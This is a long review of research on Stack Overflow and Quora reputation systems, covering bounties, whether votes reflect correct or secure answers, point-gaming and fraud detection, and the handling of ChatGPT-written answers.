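The effect of bounties varied by topic. In topics with more than 100,000 answerers, users solved 75% of questions with a bounty and 57% of those without. In topics with fewer than 1,000 answerers, they solved 58% and 47%. Where users solved more than three quarters of questions without a bounty, offering one made no difference. For questions about Flash Builder, a programming tool, users solved only 26% with a bounty, compared with 53% without, perhaps because few users had the specific knowledge those questions required.

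The best predictor of success was the number of answers a question already had. In the researchers' model, the chance of a solution was 59% for a question with no earlier answers and at least 90% for one with more than three. They suggest that later answerers build on earlier attempts. The offerer can also give the bounty to an earlier answer, so a question with four answers starts with four candidates for it. Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez found that bounties also brought more new answers to questions that were already attracting them (*Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges*, 2017, an earlier version of their study of badges). This pattern fits poorly with the company's purpose in introducing bounties, which was to help with hard questions.

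### Faster and better answers about Android

Kavaler and Filkov (2018), in *Determinants of quality, latency, and amount of Stack Overflow answers*, measured the speed and quality of answers on a narrower subject: Android's programming interfaces, the ready-made commands that apps use to work with the phone's operating system. They studied 22,366 questions posted before March 2014. Since nobody can offer a bounty in a question's first two days, they estimated the effect of bounties on speed from the roughly 2,500 questions that were answered only after that.

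The first good answer took 71.1% less time when it came during a bounty, so a wait of ten days would fall to just under three. The researchers controlled for question length, the reputation of the people involved and many other differences. Their estimates also imply about 22% more answers per question and about 81% higher odds that an answer was good.

However, Kavaler and Filkov counted a question as having a bounty only if its first good answer arrived while the bounty was running. Suppose two questions each get a bounty on day 3. One receives its first good answer on day 5, and the other on day 50, after its bounty has expired. The analysis counts only the first question as having a bounty, so the bounty appears to save 45 days even though both questions had one. The speed comparison also leaves out questions that never received a good answer. The true saving could be much smaller than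 71%. The same rule may have affected the result for quality, because a question needed a good answer to enter the bounty group.

An answer is "good" in this study if its score is more than one thousandth of the question's view count. An answer with a score of 3 passes if the question has 2,000 views but not if it has 4,000. Dividing by views prevents an answer from looking good merely because many people have read it. But a bounty might raise the ratio without improving the answer, because people who browse the featured tab are probably regular users who vote often, while many other readers arrive from a search engine and have no account to vote with.

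Neither study tested whether the winning answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues relied on the offerer's decision, and Kavaler and Filkov relied on votes. Offerers can be mistaken, and some have steered the award to a friend, according to a complaint that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues quote. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, between 7,103 answers that won a bounty and 16,395 other answers to the same questions, so differences in topic or difficulty can't explain which answers won. This can show what offerers prefer, but an expert would still have to check which answers are accurate.

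"Solved" may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, Stack Overflow opened an experiment with opinion-based questions to all its users, and such questions may not have a single right answer (Stack Overflow, 2026).

### The size of the bounty

In Zhou and colleagues' data, the share of questions solved rose from 62.9% for 50-point bounties to 88.1% for 500-point bounties. Kavaler and Filkov tested bounty size in four ways and found no significant effect on the number of answers, their speed or their quality. Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez, whose data cover the whole site up to September 2014, found a correlation of only about 0.1 between bounty size and the number of answers.

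The two bounty studies had similar results on speed. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the size of a bounty and the time to a solution. They suggest that larger bounties may go to harder questions, which could hide a real effect. An earlier study they cite found that askers on a site with cash prices paid more for difficult questions.

The studies may disagree about whether larger bounties bring more answers and more solutions partly because different people judged success. Someone who has already given up 500 points for a bounty has a strong reason to award them, even to a mediocre answer. That would raise the share of questions counted as solved in Zhou and colleagues' data without raising the votes that Kavaler and Filkov used.

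Repeat bounties could also have made bounty size look more important than it is. Because the minimum doubles each time, a user's fourth bounty on a question has to be at least 400 points, and by then the site may already have featured the question for weeks. Of the questions with more than one bounty, 92% were eventually solved. Zhou and colleagues' model accounted for the offerer's reputation and the age of the question, but not for the number of earlier bounties on it.

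The Android study may have been too small to detect an effect of bounty size. At least half the bounties in Zhou and colleagues' data were for the minimum of 50 points, so a sample of a few thousand questions would contain very few large bounties. Kavaler and Filkov acknowledge that finding no significant effect doesn't show there is none.

Their data also include years when a larger bounty didn't place a question higher on the featured tab. Zhou and colleagues' data all come from after September 2011, when a larger bounty did. If bounty size matters mainly because it improves a question's position in the list, it should matter more in the later data. The two results would then be compatible, and neither would show that answerers work harder for 500 points than for 50.

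### Attention or reward

Every bounty combines a reward with publicity. The company acknowledged in 2010 that extra attention was part of what the offerer was "paying for". Kavaler and Filkov suggest that publicity may account for a bounty's entire effect. They also suggest that answerers may want a reward but not care about its size, or that the experts who can answer hard questions already have so many points that a few hundred more hardly matter.

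The upvote experiment by Wachs and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of attention alone. Their random upvotes moved questions up the site's rankings but offered answerers no extra reward. An upvote raised an unanswered question's chance of getting an answer by 7.9 percentage points. Attention can therefore bring answers without an additional reward, although some people may have taken the upvote as a sign that the question was worth their time. The questions were also only a few hours old, and attention may help less when a question has gone unanswered for two days.

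Stack Overflow's existing records could provide more evidence. In the last 24 hours of the featured period, a 50-point bounty and a 500-point bounty that end together should appear close to each other in the list. If the larger one attracts more answers only while it is listed higher, the extra points probably work by drawing attention. For one day after the featured period, the reward is still available but the question is no longer featured. A sharp fall in new answers then would also suggest that attention matters, though some people might wrongly assume that the bounty was over.

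An experiment could separate the effects of attention and reward more cleanly. The company would take questions still unsolved after two days and randomly assign each to be featured or not, and to carry a reward or not. It would supply the rewards itself, so that the result didn't depend on who cared enough to give up points. Specialists who didn't know which group a question belonged to would grade the answers. The invented results below show the share of questions that receive a correct answer.

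| | Not featured | Featured |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10% | 30% |
| 100-point reward | 12% | 36% |

In this example, featuring a question adds 20 percentage points even without a reward. The reward adds only 2 percentage points when the question isn't featured and 6 when it is, because more people see the offer. The company could also test the effect of the reward's size by varying it from 50 to 500 reputation points while keeping the question's place in the list independent of the amount.

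If bounties turned out to work almost entirely by drawing attention to questions, the site could feature neglected questions automatically without taking reputation points from anyone. Kavaler and Filkov considered such a system but worried that people who had come to expect a reward might help less once it was gone. To study that risk, the company would have to follow the same answerers after bounties ended.

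The experiment would have been much easier to run ten years ago. Reliably detecting the 6-point effect of a reward among featured questions would take about 1,000 questions in each of the four groups, or 4,000 in all. Stack Overflow received more than 4,000 new questions on an average day at its peak, but at the September 2026 rate it would need more than four months to receive that many, and not all of them would qualify.

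## Does a high score mean that an answer is correct?

The studies of bounties, like most research on these rewards, judged answers by votes or by somebody's choice of a winner. Judging by votes is reasonable only if they are a fair guide to accuracy, and developers who use votes to train AI models make the same assumption. Readers may take a high score (upvotes minus downvotes) as a sign that an answer is correct, and a high reputation total as a sign that its author is an expert. Both signs can mislead, because an expert's careful answer may score low if hardly anyone reads it, and a beginner can earn thousands of reputation points by asking one popular question.

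### Popular code that is insecure

The most direct evidence about answers comes from computer security. Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, studied Java code that people posted on Stack Overflow from 2008 to 2017. They searched for code that seemed to use security libraries, picked out snippets that occurred more than once, and read 8,690 of them. They counted a snippet as insecure if it broke any rule on a fixed list, for instance by using an encryption key that was too short or by trusting every certificate. (A website uses a certificate to prove its identity, so a program that trusts all of them can't detect an impostor.)

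Of the 1,429 answers with relevant code, 45% were insecure. For encrypted connections, the share was 70%.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Share that the asker had accepted | 38% | 37% |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Average views of the page | about 18,700 | about 36,500 |

The average score of the insecure answers was almost three times that of the secure ones, but this doesn't show that voters generally preferred them. A few very popular answers can greatly raise an average. For example, nine answers that score 3 and one that scores 113 average 14. When Fischer and colleagues compared the two groups by rank, which limits the influence of extreme scores, they found no significant difference (p = 0.97). Acceptance was no better as a guide, since 45% of the 536 answers that askers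 had accepted were insecure, the same share as among the rest.

The likely reason is that voters and askers can see whether code works but often can't see whether it is safe. A programmer whose app fails to connect to a website can make the error disappear by setting the app to accept every certificate. The app then runs, the asker accepts the answer, and nothing goes wrong until somebody attacks it. Fischer and colleagues found 32 answers with similar code, and askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a real product, and six others had a comment about the danger. The remaining 25 had no warning.

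*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), an earlier paper that Fischer and colleagues cite, reported that insecure code from the site had reached 196,403 Android apps. It likewise concluded that votes can't give users a reliable estimate of security.

The sample contains only code that appeared more than once, which tended to be on busier pages, so the 45% is not an estimate for all security answers. Some of the advice met the standards of its day, but changing standards explain only part of the problem. MD5 is an old method of turning data into a short code that programs can use to check passwords or files. The number of answers recommending it peaked in 2014, two years after the malware Flame had exploited its weakness.

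### Errors in other code

Programmers also copy errors other than security flaws. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Tianyi Zhang and others found that 31% of the posts they examined misused Java's programming interfaces.

Users can edit answers long after posting them, so a result from one year may not hold in another. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, repeated six earlier security studies with data from 2022 or 2023, and four of them gave significantly different results. The other two, both on Java's encryption tools, gave similar results. This is some reason to think that Fischer and colleagues' findings still describe the site's archive, but the relation between insecure code and votes may have changed even if the rate of insecure code has not.

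Jallow and Bugiel scanned C and C++ snippets with a program that detects known types of weakness. It found weaknesses in 30,254 snippets, compared with 11,748 in the original study, which used data from December 2018. They used a newer version of the scanner, so part of the increase may come from better detection. The first version contained a weakness in 93% of the flawed snippets, and users had never revised 81% of them.

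Readers do notice security problems. About 8% of the 49 million comments that Jallow and Bugiel examined concerned security, and these appeared on 3.1 million posts. Only about 98,000 of those posts, or 3%, also received an edit whose description mentioned security. The share actually repaired is probably higher, because most people who edit code leave no description. Even so, someone who reads only the code and its score could miss many warnings.

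### Answers that go out of date

An answer can also be correct when it is posted and wrong a few years later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for answers with comments containing words such as "obsolete" or "deprecated". They found 52,177 in the August 2017 data. In a hand-checked sample, three quarters of the answers were out of date.

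Zhang and colleagues then read 669 confirmed cases. Users had updated 20.5% of these answers after the comment and had posted a newer answer in 6.3% of cases. These responses took 118 days on average. About 44% of all flagged answers were accepted answers, but the researchers found no asker who had moved the acceptance mark to another answer.

In 58% of cases, the comment pointing out that an answer was obsolete came within a day of the answer, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of obsolete answers were probably obsolete when posted. This may be an overestimate, because people involved in a question are likely to read a new answer closely on its first day, while an answer that goes out of date after five years may never get such a comment.

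Zhang and colleagues also looked for outdated answers without relying on comments. Internet engineers publish numbered documents called RFCs, many of which set technical standards, and replace some of them with newer ones. The researchers found 10,793 answers that mentioned an RFC that engineers had since replaced. Users had updated 611 of them, or 5.7%. But about 64% of the outdated answers that the researchers read by hand could still help somebody with older software.

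Votes are poor at showing that an answer has become outdated because they accumulate. Someone who upvoted an answer in 2010 has little reason to return in 2017 and withdraw the vote. A later reader who finds that the answer no longer works may not have enough points to downvote it, and those who do lose a point for downvoting. The score can therefore reflect how useful an answer used to be, which matters more now that Stack Overflow is largely an archive.

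### Early answers and long answers

Even when answers never go out of date, earlier ones collect more votes and acceptances simply because they have been there longer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* addresses this problem in data from both Stack Overflow and the network's mathematics site.

An early answer's advantage can last for years. Suppose a question has 12,000 readers in its first year, and 1% of them upvote the only answer, giving it 120 upvotes. Someone then posts an answer that is twice as likely to be upvoted by a reader. The page now has only 1,200 readers a year, so the new answer gains 24 upvotes annually and the old one gains 12. The better answer will need ten years to catch up, and longer if readers stop at the first answer they see.

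An answer's early lead in votes can grow once the asker accepts it. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a 2015 study by Gantayat and others, which found that voters favour an accepted answer over alternatives that had similar or higher scores before the acceptance. An asker who accepts the first answer that works may therefore influence hundreds of later votes. Because acceptance affects votes, the two are not independent evidence, and an answer with both gives a reader little more reason for confidence than an answer with only one.

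Longer answers do well too. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) analysed data in which the accepted answer was the longest one 63% of the time. Accepted answers averaged 1,160 characters, and the others averaged 754. If length made no difference, the accepted answer would be the longest about half the time on questions with two answers, and about a third of the time on questions with three. But a longer answer has room for an explanation and a working example, so askers may have been right to prefer it.

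In *Perceptions of Answer Quality in an Online Technical Question and Answer Forum*, Hart and Sarma (2014) tested how length affects ratings, using only correct answers. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept the 34 who passed a short Java test. Each person rated twelve answers to six questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Long answers averaged 3.93 and short ones 3.50. Correctness can't explain the gap, but completeness, which raters often mentioned in their comments, may. With only twelve answers, the gap could also come from something else about the particular long answers chosen.

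Hart and Sarma also put invented reputation totals beside the answers, either about 140,000 points or about 20,000, and swapped the totals between two versions of the survey. The totals made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that readers ignore reputation, because 20,000 points is already a very high total and some raters may not have known what the numbers meant. The experiment didn't test how people would treat an author with a low total, such as 50 points.

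Readers seem to rely most on cues such as an answer's position and length when they have many answers to compare. In *The Myopia of Crowds* (2017), Burghardt and colleagues found that these two cues had more influence on which answers people chose as the number of answers grew. Errors may also be more common on pages with many answers. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* (2025) found more errors in Stack Overflow code when a question had more answers. Longer code also broke more coding rules, as one would expect from code with more lines.

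### Where a user's points come from

The argument for treating points as a sign of expertise is that people earn most of them by answering questions. Wang, German and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, using March 2017 data on 93,053 users who had at least 1,000 points and had been registered for more than a year. Of these, 78.5% had earned more than half their points from upvotes on answers, and 13.8% from upvotes on questions. For nearly all the others, no single activity accounted for more than half.

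The share of users who owe most of their points to questions would be higher today, because Wang and colleagues counted 5 points for an upvote on a question, and the 2019 change raised that to 10. Under the old rule, a user with 60 upvotes on questions and 40 on answers had 300 points from questions and 400 from answers. The same votes are now worth 600 and 400. Asking a good question takes a different skill from knowing the answer.

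Even points from answers can be misleading, because a few answers earn so many of them. The typical user in the study had written 60 answers, of which about 35% earned nothing, while the most successful one supplied 12% of the user's total points. In an extreme case, one accepted answer had 27,928 upvotes, which at 10 points each would be 279,280 points. Only 105 people on the site had more points than that in total.

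Wang and colleagues proposed a "v-index", modelled on a measure of academics' citations, to reduce the influence of a single popular answer. A user's v-index is the largest number v for which v of their answers have at least v upvotes each. A user whose four answers have 500, 3, 2 and 1 upvotes earns 5,060 points from them but has a v-index of 2. A user with ten answers that have 10 upvotes each earns 1,000 points and has a v-index of 10. The index rewards consistency, but it is still based on votes, so it has all the problems that votes have as a test of accuracy.

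### Points and expertise

The study of insecure Java code allows a rough test of whether people with many points give more accurate answers. Of the 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 points, 34% were insecure, compared with 47% of the other 1,221 answers. (The paper's introduction gives 26 of 72 for the high-scoring users, a similar rate.) A very high total is therefore some evidence of quality. Fischer and colleagues conclude that reputation can't identify trustworthy advice on security, which is a fair warning about individual answers because a one-in-three chance of insecure code is far too high to accept.

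Across the whole range of reputation, the relationship was much weaker. Given a random secure answer and a random insecure one, whoever wrote the secure one would have more points only about 53 or 54% of the time. One reason may be that points come from every subject on the site, so a user can earn 50,000 by explaining web page layout and still know little about encryption. Activity was also a weak guide in Jallow and Bugiel's C and C++ data. Users who had contributed more code revisions had slightly fewer weaknesses for the amount they posted, but the number of revisions explained only 3.6% of the variation between users.

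People also collect more points the longer they stay, so points would be a better sign of expertise if people's answers improved over that time. Posnett, Warburg and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Stack Exchange*, found no sign of this. Most of their published results come from Server Fault, a Stack Exchange site for people who manage computer systems, with data up to May 2012. They grouped people who had written more than ten answers by the average score of their first five. The top 5% kept scoring higher than everyone else. The bottom 5% improved somewhat but still lagged behind.

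Posnett and colleagues also split each person's time on the site in half and found almost the same distribution of scores in both halves. They conclude that experts are already experts when they join. If so, a site could identify promising answerers from a handful of posts, long before they had earned many reputation points.

This conclusion again depends on votes. Someone who writes about popular subjects will get high scores throughout, whatever the quality of the answers. Average scores on Server Fault also fell over most of the period, perhaps because so many more people were answering, so a person whose scores held steady may have been improving after all. To find out, specialists would have to grade each person's early and late answers without knowing which were which.

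### Authority and followers on Quora

Quora gives readers no point total to judge by. For *Who is Authoritative?*, Paul, Hong and Chi (2012) collected data on the site in 2011 and interviewed ten of its more active users about whom they believed. These users relied on real names, the short biographies that writers supplied, and writers' past answers, and they particularly valued first-hand knowledge. One had seen the mayor of Palo Alto explain why the city hall was so big. Another recalled a former bomb squad member explaining whether real bombs have digital countdowns.

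Expertise stated in a writer's biography differs from a vote because the reader learns how the writer came to know something. But the biography may be false, and a real expert may be wrong about another field, such as an astrophysicist answering a question about tax.

The interviews suggested that some votes had little to do with the answer, though ten interviews are too few to show how common this was. One user upvoted acquaintances so that they would notice his name. Another said that a writer with many followers would get upvotes "even if it doesn't make any sense", and that once a long answer had many upvotes, nobody saw the other answers.

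Wang, Gill and colleagues (2013), in *Wisdom in the Social Crowd*, measured the effect of followers on a larger scale. In August and September 2012 they collected about 437,000 Quora questions and 979,000 answers. The 5% of users with the most followers got 30 to 40% of the votes on their answers from those followers. For other users, the share was below 10%. These votes affected what readers saw, because Quora placed the answer with the most upvotes first on 85% of questions. Followers can therefore lift an answer without a voting ring, a group of accounts that agree to upvote one another's posts.

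It is hard to say how much of this is unfair. People attract followers partly by writing good answers, and followers see a writer's new answers in their feeds. Suppose a well-known writer's answer has 100 upvotes, 35 of them from followers, and an unknown specialist's has 70, 5 of them from followers. Without the followers' votes, the two would tie at 65. But some of the 35 followers would have found and upvoted the answer anyway, so removing all of their votes would overcorrect.

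The same uncertainty applies to answers from people who follow the asker. Most questions received no such answers. When they did, the followers' answers got more votes than the average answer to the same question in over half of cases. Followers may take more care over a question from someone they know, or they may have more friends among the voters. Wang and colleagues used votes to measure quality, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

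### What votes are good for

These tests may miss much of the value of voting. Researchers who look for insecure code start with answers that contain relevant code, which leaves out many of the worst answers. Voters can push down answers that ignore the question or don't work, and moderators can delete spam. A score may help readers avoid these even if it can't distinguish secure code from insecure code.

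Suppose a site has 1,000 answers, of which 300 are useless, and voters give 250 of the useless ones negative scores. The other 700 all work, but 45% of them are insecure, whatever their score. A reader who ignores every answer with a negative score has 750 left, of which only 50, or 7%, are useless. But all 315 of the insecure working answers are still among them, so voting hasn't reduced the security risk.

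There is limited evidence that high-scoring answers are correct. Paul and colleagues' interviewees thought that good answers generally got votes. *GBM Returns the Best Prediction Performance among Regression Approaches* found that the Stack Overflow community seemed to pay more attention to better code. In Stack Overflow data up to July 2012, Wang, Gill and colleagues found that only 7% of accepted answers had fewer votes than the average answer to the same question. But askers and voters may agree partly because accepting an answer attracts votes to it.

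Votes should be most reliable for detecting faults that people discover as soon as they try an answer. If a recent answer suggests a fix for an error message, a high score is good evidence that the fix will make the message go away. A high score is much weaker evidence that a method of storing passwords is safe, or that advice from 2012 still applies. For those questions, the comments may be more useful than the score. Zhang and colleagues read answers that were confirmed to be obsolete, and found that 79% of the comments pointing out the problem gave some evidence and 45% supplied a solution.

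## How do people game the points, and how much is caught?

Votes become a worse guide to quality when people set out to collect them. Some users stay within the rules and choose work that earns many points for little effort. Others cheat, for instance by arranging votes with friends. Stack Overflow doesn't publish who voted for whom or how much fraud it finds, so researchers have had to infer both from public data.

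### Easy questions and duplicates

Points tend to favour easy questions. Suppose a hard question takes an hour to answer and brings two upvotes and an acceptance, or 35 points. In the same hour, the answerer could reply to six easy questions and earn 105 points if each reply gets one upvote and askers accept three of them. Duplicate questions are especially tempting to answer, because a user who recognises one earns nothing for linking to the earlier question but perhaps 25 points for writing the answer again.

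Roy, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Reputation Collectors in Community Question Answering (CQA) Sites*, tried to find the people who do this. They used data up to December 2015 from nine Stack Exchange sites, on subjects from physics to video games, but not from Stack Overflow. They counted an answer as low-quality if its score was zero or negative. They defined a "Reputation Collector" as someone who had at least one such answer accepted, mostly answered askers with fewer points than the site's average, and had at least five of those answers accepted.

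On average across the nine sites, collectors made up 1.05% of registered users and posted 18.88% of the low-quality answers. Many registered users have never answered anything, so collectors are a larger share of the people who answer. On Programmers, a site about software development, the 161 collectors were 0.09% of the 176,587 registered users but 1.7% of the 9,686 who had posted a low-quality answer. These 161 users wrote 14.8% of the site's low-quality answers.

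Even the 1.7% doesn't show that collectors write worse answers than other people, because Roy and colleagues don't report collectors' share of all answers. If the 161 collectors wrote 15% of all answers on the site, they would write about 15% of the low-quality ones without being any worse than average. The same applies to duplicate questions on Programmers, where collectors were 3.7% of the people who answered and wrote 17.8% of the answers.

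The definition also makes the result partly circular, because nobody could count as a collector without a low-scoring answer. An accepted answer with a score of zero may have been a good one that only the asker read. The study shows that a small group wrote many answers to people with few points, but some of them may simply have liked helping beginners. Roy and colleagues warn that collectors could use their privileges to delete good posts, but the collectors averaged only 474 points, which on Stack Overflow would not be enough even to edit other people's posts without review.

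### Editing for badges

In *How Do Users Revise Answers on Technical Q&A Websites?*, Wang, Chen and Hassan (2018) examined 3,871,966 revisions to Stack Overflow answers between August 2008 and March 2017. Three badges reward this work: Strunk & White for editing 80 posts, Archaeologist for editing 100 posts that had been inactive for six months, and Copy Editor for editing 500 posts by other people. Badge-holders made a median of one revision on ordinary days when they revised anything, compared with 4 to 11, depending on the badge, on the day they earned a badge. A quarter of badge-holders never revised another answer after their first badge.

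People are more likely to reach any target on a busy day, so the busy award days may be largely an illusion of the kind that Hoernle and colleagues described. On days when badge-holders revised anything, they averaged 3.0 revisions, with a variance of 27. By Hoernle's rule, the expected number of revisions on the award day is 3 + 27/3 = 12, even if nobody cares about badges. The rule applies to one person's activity, and these figures mix heavy and light editors, so 12 is probably too high, but chance could still account for much of the apparent rush.

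Wang, Chen and Hassan measured the quality of revisions by how often somebody else undid them. This happened to 0.2% of revisions when a user made only one that day, and to 1.2% when a user made more than 50. Even then, about 99% of the revisions survived, though some of those were probably bad edits that nobody noticed. On the other hand, about 30% of the reversals in a sample concerned formatting that people disliked, while 17% concerned incorrect changes to code.

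The median revision also shrank, from 147 characters changed on days with fewer than ten revisions to 17 on days with at least a hundred. People who edit in bulk seem to make mostly trivial changes, with a small increase in harmful ones. The study didn't compare people close to a badge with equally busy people who weren't, so it can't show how much of this the badges caused.

Most of these revisions took effect without review, but users with fewer than 2,000 points can only suggest edits to other people's posts. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,888,805 suggestions from 2011 to May 2023, of which reviewers rejected 15.7%. In a random sample of 690 rejected edits, 53% would have improved the post little and 26% would have made it wrong or otherwise harmed it. At those rates, reviewers rejected about 8% of all suggestions as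 trivial and 4% as harmful. According to users' complaints, reviewers also approved some trivial edits, so the true share is higher than 8%. Some trivial edits came from people collecting two points at a time, and others from newcomers who didn't yet know what a useful edit was.

### Six kinds of fraud

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected reports of outright cheating from two sites where users discuss how Stack Overflow and its sister sites work. In March 2018 they searched for "voting ring" and read 1,697 of the 8,551 posts they found. Of those they read, 74 described a kind of fraud. These posts covered six kinds, and a further search in September 2020 found no others.

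Voting rings were the most common kind of gaming in the posts, though a search for "voting ring" would be likely to produce that result. In one version, a member asks a question, friends answer it, and everyone upvotes everyone else. Suppose three friends each ask one question and answer the other two. Each accepts one answer and has one accepted, and all three upvote one another's posts. At today's values, each friend earns 22 points as an asker and 55 as an answerer. The total of 77 is enough to offer a bounty, even if nobody outside the group has read their posts. New accounts couldn't vote at the time, but one complaint described users who accepted each other's answers until they had enough points to start upvoting.

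The posts in a ring can be worthless. One user described many students from a single university who created dozens of accounts, asked terrible questions and answered them with mostly plagiarised text. In another version of the ring, a user goes through a friend's existing posts and upvotes them, which is harder to distinguish from admiration.

Askers can also commit fraud with bounties by giving them to a friend instead of the best answerer. One user complained of answering a question on the day a 50-point bounty was offered and hearing nothing for five days. Hours before the deadline, a new user posted nearly the same answer with some of the names in the code changed, and the asker accepted it within minutes. This creates no new points, because the bounty comes out of the offerer's own points, but it can give the recipient new privileges. Another complaint was about a user with many points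 who had placed bounties on three questions to lift someone else to the level needed for moderation powers.

In the other version of bounty fraud, an asker offers a bounty to attract upvotes to the question. Members of a ring can supply these votes, although the bounty's publicity may also bring in honest ones. When a question upvote earned 5 points, an asker needed 11 upvotes to profit from a 50-point bounty. Since the reward rose to 10 points in 2019, six have been enough.

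The other four kinds are simpler:

- **Revenge voting:** someone downvotes a person's posts after a quarrel, which costs the victim points and makes the posts less visible.
- **Badge hunting:** a group targets the Reversal badge, which rewards an answer scoring at least 20 on a question scoring −5 or lower. Members downvote the question and upvote a friend's answer.
- **Edit gaming:** a user suggests many meaningless edits for two points each.
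- **Closing rings:** a group agrees to get someone's questions closed. Users suspected that these existed, but one wrote that it was unclear whether they were always malicious.

### Two fraud detectors

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues then built two programs to find people who were inflating their own points. One looks for groups, using who answers whom because the public data don't show who cast each vote. It starts with the 21,072 users who had answered a question from someone who had also answered one of theirs. It links askers to answerers and uses a standard algorithm to divide the network into groups whose members interact mostly with each other. It then flags groups that are cut off from everyone else and whose members behave suspiciously, for example by answering each other at least eight times and always within a day.

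The jump detector looks for users who gained points unusually fast between two copies of the site's data, about three months apart. For each user it calculates

φ = (user's gain − average gain) / average gain,

and flags anyone whose φ is above a chosen level. The average gain among active users was around 15 points, so a φ of 65 corresponds to a gain of about 990.

The researchers checked flagged users' public point histories and counted a user as a probable fraud if Stack Overflow had ever cancelled votes on their posts. The table shows some of the settings they tested, using data from September 2018 to March 2019.

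| What the program looked for | Users flagged | Users checked | Share with cancelled votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated group, at least 8 answers, all within a day | 111 | 111 | 73% |
| Isolated group, at least 10 answers, all accepted | 69 | 64 | 69% |
| Isolated group, nearly identical questions | 81 | 81 | 41% |
| Gain of more than about 435 points | 20,566 | 84 | 61% |
| Gain of more than about 990 points | 7,380 | 87 | 86% |
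| Gain of more than about 1,965 points | 1,858 | 91 | 87% |

Overall, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues say, Stack Overflow had taken points from around 60 to 80% of the users their programs flagged. But losing points is weak evidence of fraud. A user's reputation history shows "User was removed" whenever the account of someone who voted for their posts is deleted, even if the voter asked for the deletion. People with more votes are more likely to have such an entry. If one upvote in a thousand disappeared for innocent reasons, someone with 50 upvotes would have about a 5% chance of losing at least one, and someone with 2,000 would have about an 86% chance.

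This matters most for the jump detector, because an honest expert can gain 990 points in three months from little more than one upvote a day. The probable frauds that the jump detector found had an average of 19,190 points and had lost an average of 147, or less than 1%. Those found by the group detector averaged 5,501 points and had lost an average of 260, or nearly 5%. The evidence is therefore better that the group detector is finding fraud, although the jump detector's two strictest settings have the highest percentages in the table.

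### Why nobody knows the rate of fraud

The 60 to 80% is a share of the users the programs flagged as suspicious, so it doesn't measure how many cheats the programs missed. If the group detector flags 111 people and 81 of them are cheating, its success rate is 73% whether the site has 100 cheats in all or 20,000.

The researchers also used Stack Overflow's own decisions to judge who was cheating, so fraud that the company had missed counted as honest behaviour. They could study only accounts that still existed, which excluded the worst offenders because the company deletes their accounts.

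There is better evidence on how quickly the company acts against the groups it notices. The setting for quick answers flagged 37 groups. In 30 of them (81%), at least one member had lost points, and in 20, every member had. In 80% of those 30 groups, the company had cancelled votes for at least one member while the group was still exchanging answers, and in 87% it had done so by a month after the last answer. The members who lost no points may have escaped detection, or they may have been honest people who knew a cheat.

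### Machine-written answers

Voting rings need friends or extra accounts, but since November 2022 anyone has been able to produce plausible answers with ChatGPT. Stack Overflow banned such answers on December 5, five days after ChatGPT's release. According to Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, moderators banned them because they read well but were often wrong, and arrived faster than volunteers could check them. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reports that the ban was temporary at first, and that moderators could punish users for posting ChatGPT answers even if the posts would otherwise have been acceptable.

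The point system gives people a reason to post answers they haven't checked. An author gains 10 points for each upvote and loses 2 for each downvote, so an answer earns points overall whenever more than one sixth of its votes are upvotes. An answer with one upvote and four downvotes, for example, still earns its author two points. The incentive existed before AI, but writing a poor answer used to take time. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, a discussion on a forum for Python programmers, one participant worried that users and bots would collect points this way before posting spam. No study has measured how many people posted machine-written answers for points and how many thought they were helping.

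Moderators can't easily recognise answers written by ChatGPT. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fluent ChatGPT reply that recommends a nonexistent command for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The paper's detector gets a ChatGPT answer to the same question and measures whether the suspect answer is more similar to that or to a human answer. The detector outperformed several general ones, and Stack Overflow's moderators took down 47 answers it had flagged.

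Ma and colleagues built and tested the detector with human answers that had all been accepted, had more than five upvotes, and came from people with over 1,000 points. Its accuracy on newcomers' answers could be quite different, and newcomers have no record to point to if someone accuses them. Even a good detector can make many false accusations. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are machine-written, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of human answers. It flags 450 machine-written answers and 475 human ones, so more than half of the accusations are wrong.

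False accusations were part of a dispute between the company and its volunteer moderators. In May 2023, moderators were told to stop relying on AI detectors, and they went on strike from June to August, by Liu's dates. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), they were protesting the company's decision to prohibit them from removing AI-generated content. After negotiations, the company agreed to let them remove it. In February 2026, Ma and colleagues described the ban on AI-generated content as still in force.

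Bans seem to reduce machine-written answers without eliminating them. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) used a detector to estimate how common such answers were on Stack Exchange sites up to April 2023. They continued to appear after bans but were significantly less common on sites with a ban. The estimate depends on the detector, which would miss answers that people had reworded to avoid it.

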